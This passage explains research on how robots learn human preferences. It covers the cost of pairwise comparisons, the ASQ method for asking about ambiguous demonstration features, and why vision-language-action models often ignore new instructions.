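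Comparison questions can add up quickly. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people to tell an assistive robot how they wanted it to behave. Comparing every pair of the robot's 18 possible settings would have taken 153 choices. Participants became severely fatigued and completed only about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, a pace at which all 153 would have taken almost two hours. When people could describe what they wanted in their own words, they used 73 words on average. Testing every pair somewhat overstates the effort that choices require, because a good sorting method can rank 18 options with fewer than 60 comparisons if the answers are consistent.

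Choices can also be combined with a demonstration. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), people taught a robot arm either with five demonstrations or with a mix of demonstration and choices. The researchers picked these amounts because a simulated robot had learned about equally well from both.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

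A robot could look for gaps in its demonstrations and ask about them, instead of waiting for its owner to notice a problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a method called ASQ that does this by measuring how much each feature varies. Suppose someone carries a cup across a table several times, always keeping it upright but at widely varying distances from a laptop. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have neglected it while concentrating on the cup.

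The program compares this variation with simulations in which a robot either controls the distance or ignores it. A language model limits the search to features that people would probably care about. The robot then reports that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

To learn from all the demonstrations together, ASQ extends the noisily rational model. Instead of one number β for the person's reliability, each feature has its own:

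P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(path) + β₂w₂φ₂(path) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(path))

If β for the laptop is near zero, the path contains almost no information about the laptop's weight. ASQ therefore uses a low β for the laptop in the original demonstrations and a high β in those given after the question. In simulation, with up to five extra demonstrations, ASQ recovered the reward better than requesting demonstrations about randomly chosen features did.

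Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before they gave extra demonstrations, the robot either named the feature it was uncertain about, showed its current behavior, or gave no guidance. The reward score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its behavior and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

Most of this small gain depended on the separate β values, which ASQ had used only for demonstrations given after the robot named a feature. Without them, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named a feature. When all three conditions used them, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature still matters, because it gives the learner a reason to assume that the person was paying attention to it. But the robot always named the right feature, and participants already knew all the objectives,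 so the study didn't test whether the method finds real gaps.

The questions didn't reduce people's work either. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in every condition and reported similar workloads. Five preferred to hear which feature was unclear, five preferred to watch the robot's current behavior, and two preferred no guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether a feature matters, which could save demonstrations when the answer is no.

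ASQ could also miss some gaps. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, the hand's final distance from the bowl barely varies, so the program could infer that the person was controlling that distance. The language model might prevent this by marking the bowl as irrelevant, but then the robot would be relying on common sense about kitchens instead of on the demonstrations.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

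Even a clear instruction helps only if it changes what the robot does. Vision-language-action models often learn to ignore instructions if the scenes they train on usually reveal the task. Fang and colleagues measured how often such models touched the object named in a new instruction, whether or not they completed the task. π0.5 touched the named object in 31 percent of trials and the object from its old task in 66 percent. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 5 and 84 percent.

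They describe the problem with Bayes' rule, where *o* is the camera image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) × P(ℓ | a, o)

If the old action is 99 times as likely as the new one based on the image alone, and the instruction fits the new action 10 times as well, the old action is still about 10 times as likely. Exaggerating the instruction's effect can help. One version of this method uses a separate model trained without language. On a real robot, it increased how often the robot touched the right object by 9.4 percentage points on average, and task success by 17.2 points.

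CIVIL and InterPReT avoid part of this problem by using words to restrict what the policy can respond to. A policy trained on images without the bowl can't learn to follow the bowl, even if the bowl would have predicted the person's movements well. In Dai and colleagues' real-robot tests, CIVIL also did better on all four tasks than a method that gave the policy the words as an extra input.

But Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget to mention an important object. If someone names the cup and the coffee machine but not the laptop, CIVIL blacks out the laptop in the training images. The robot then can't learn to avoid it, even if the person steers around it in every demonstration.
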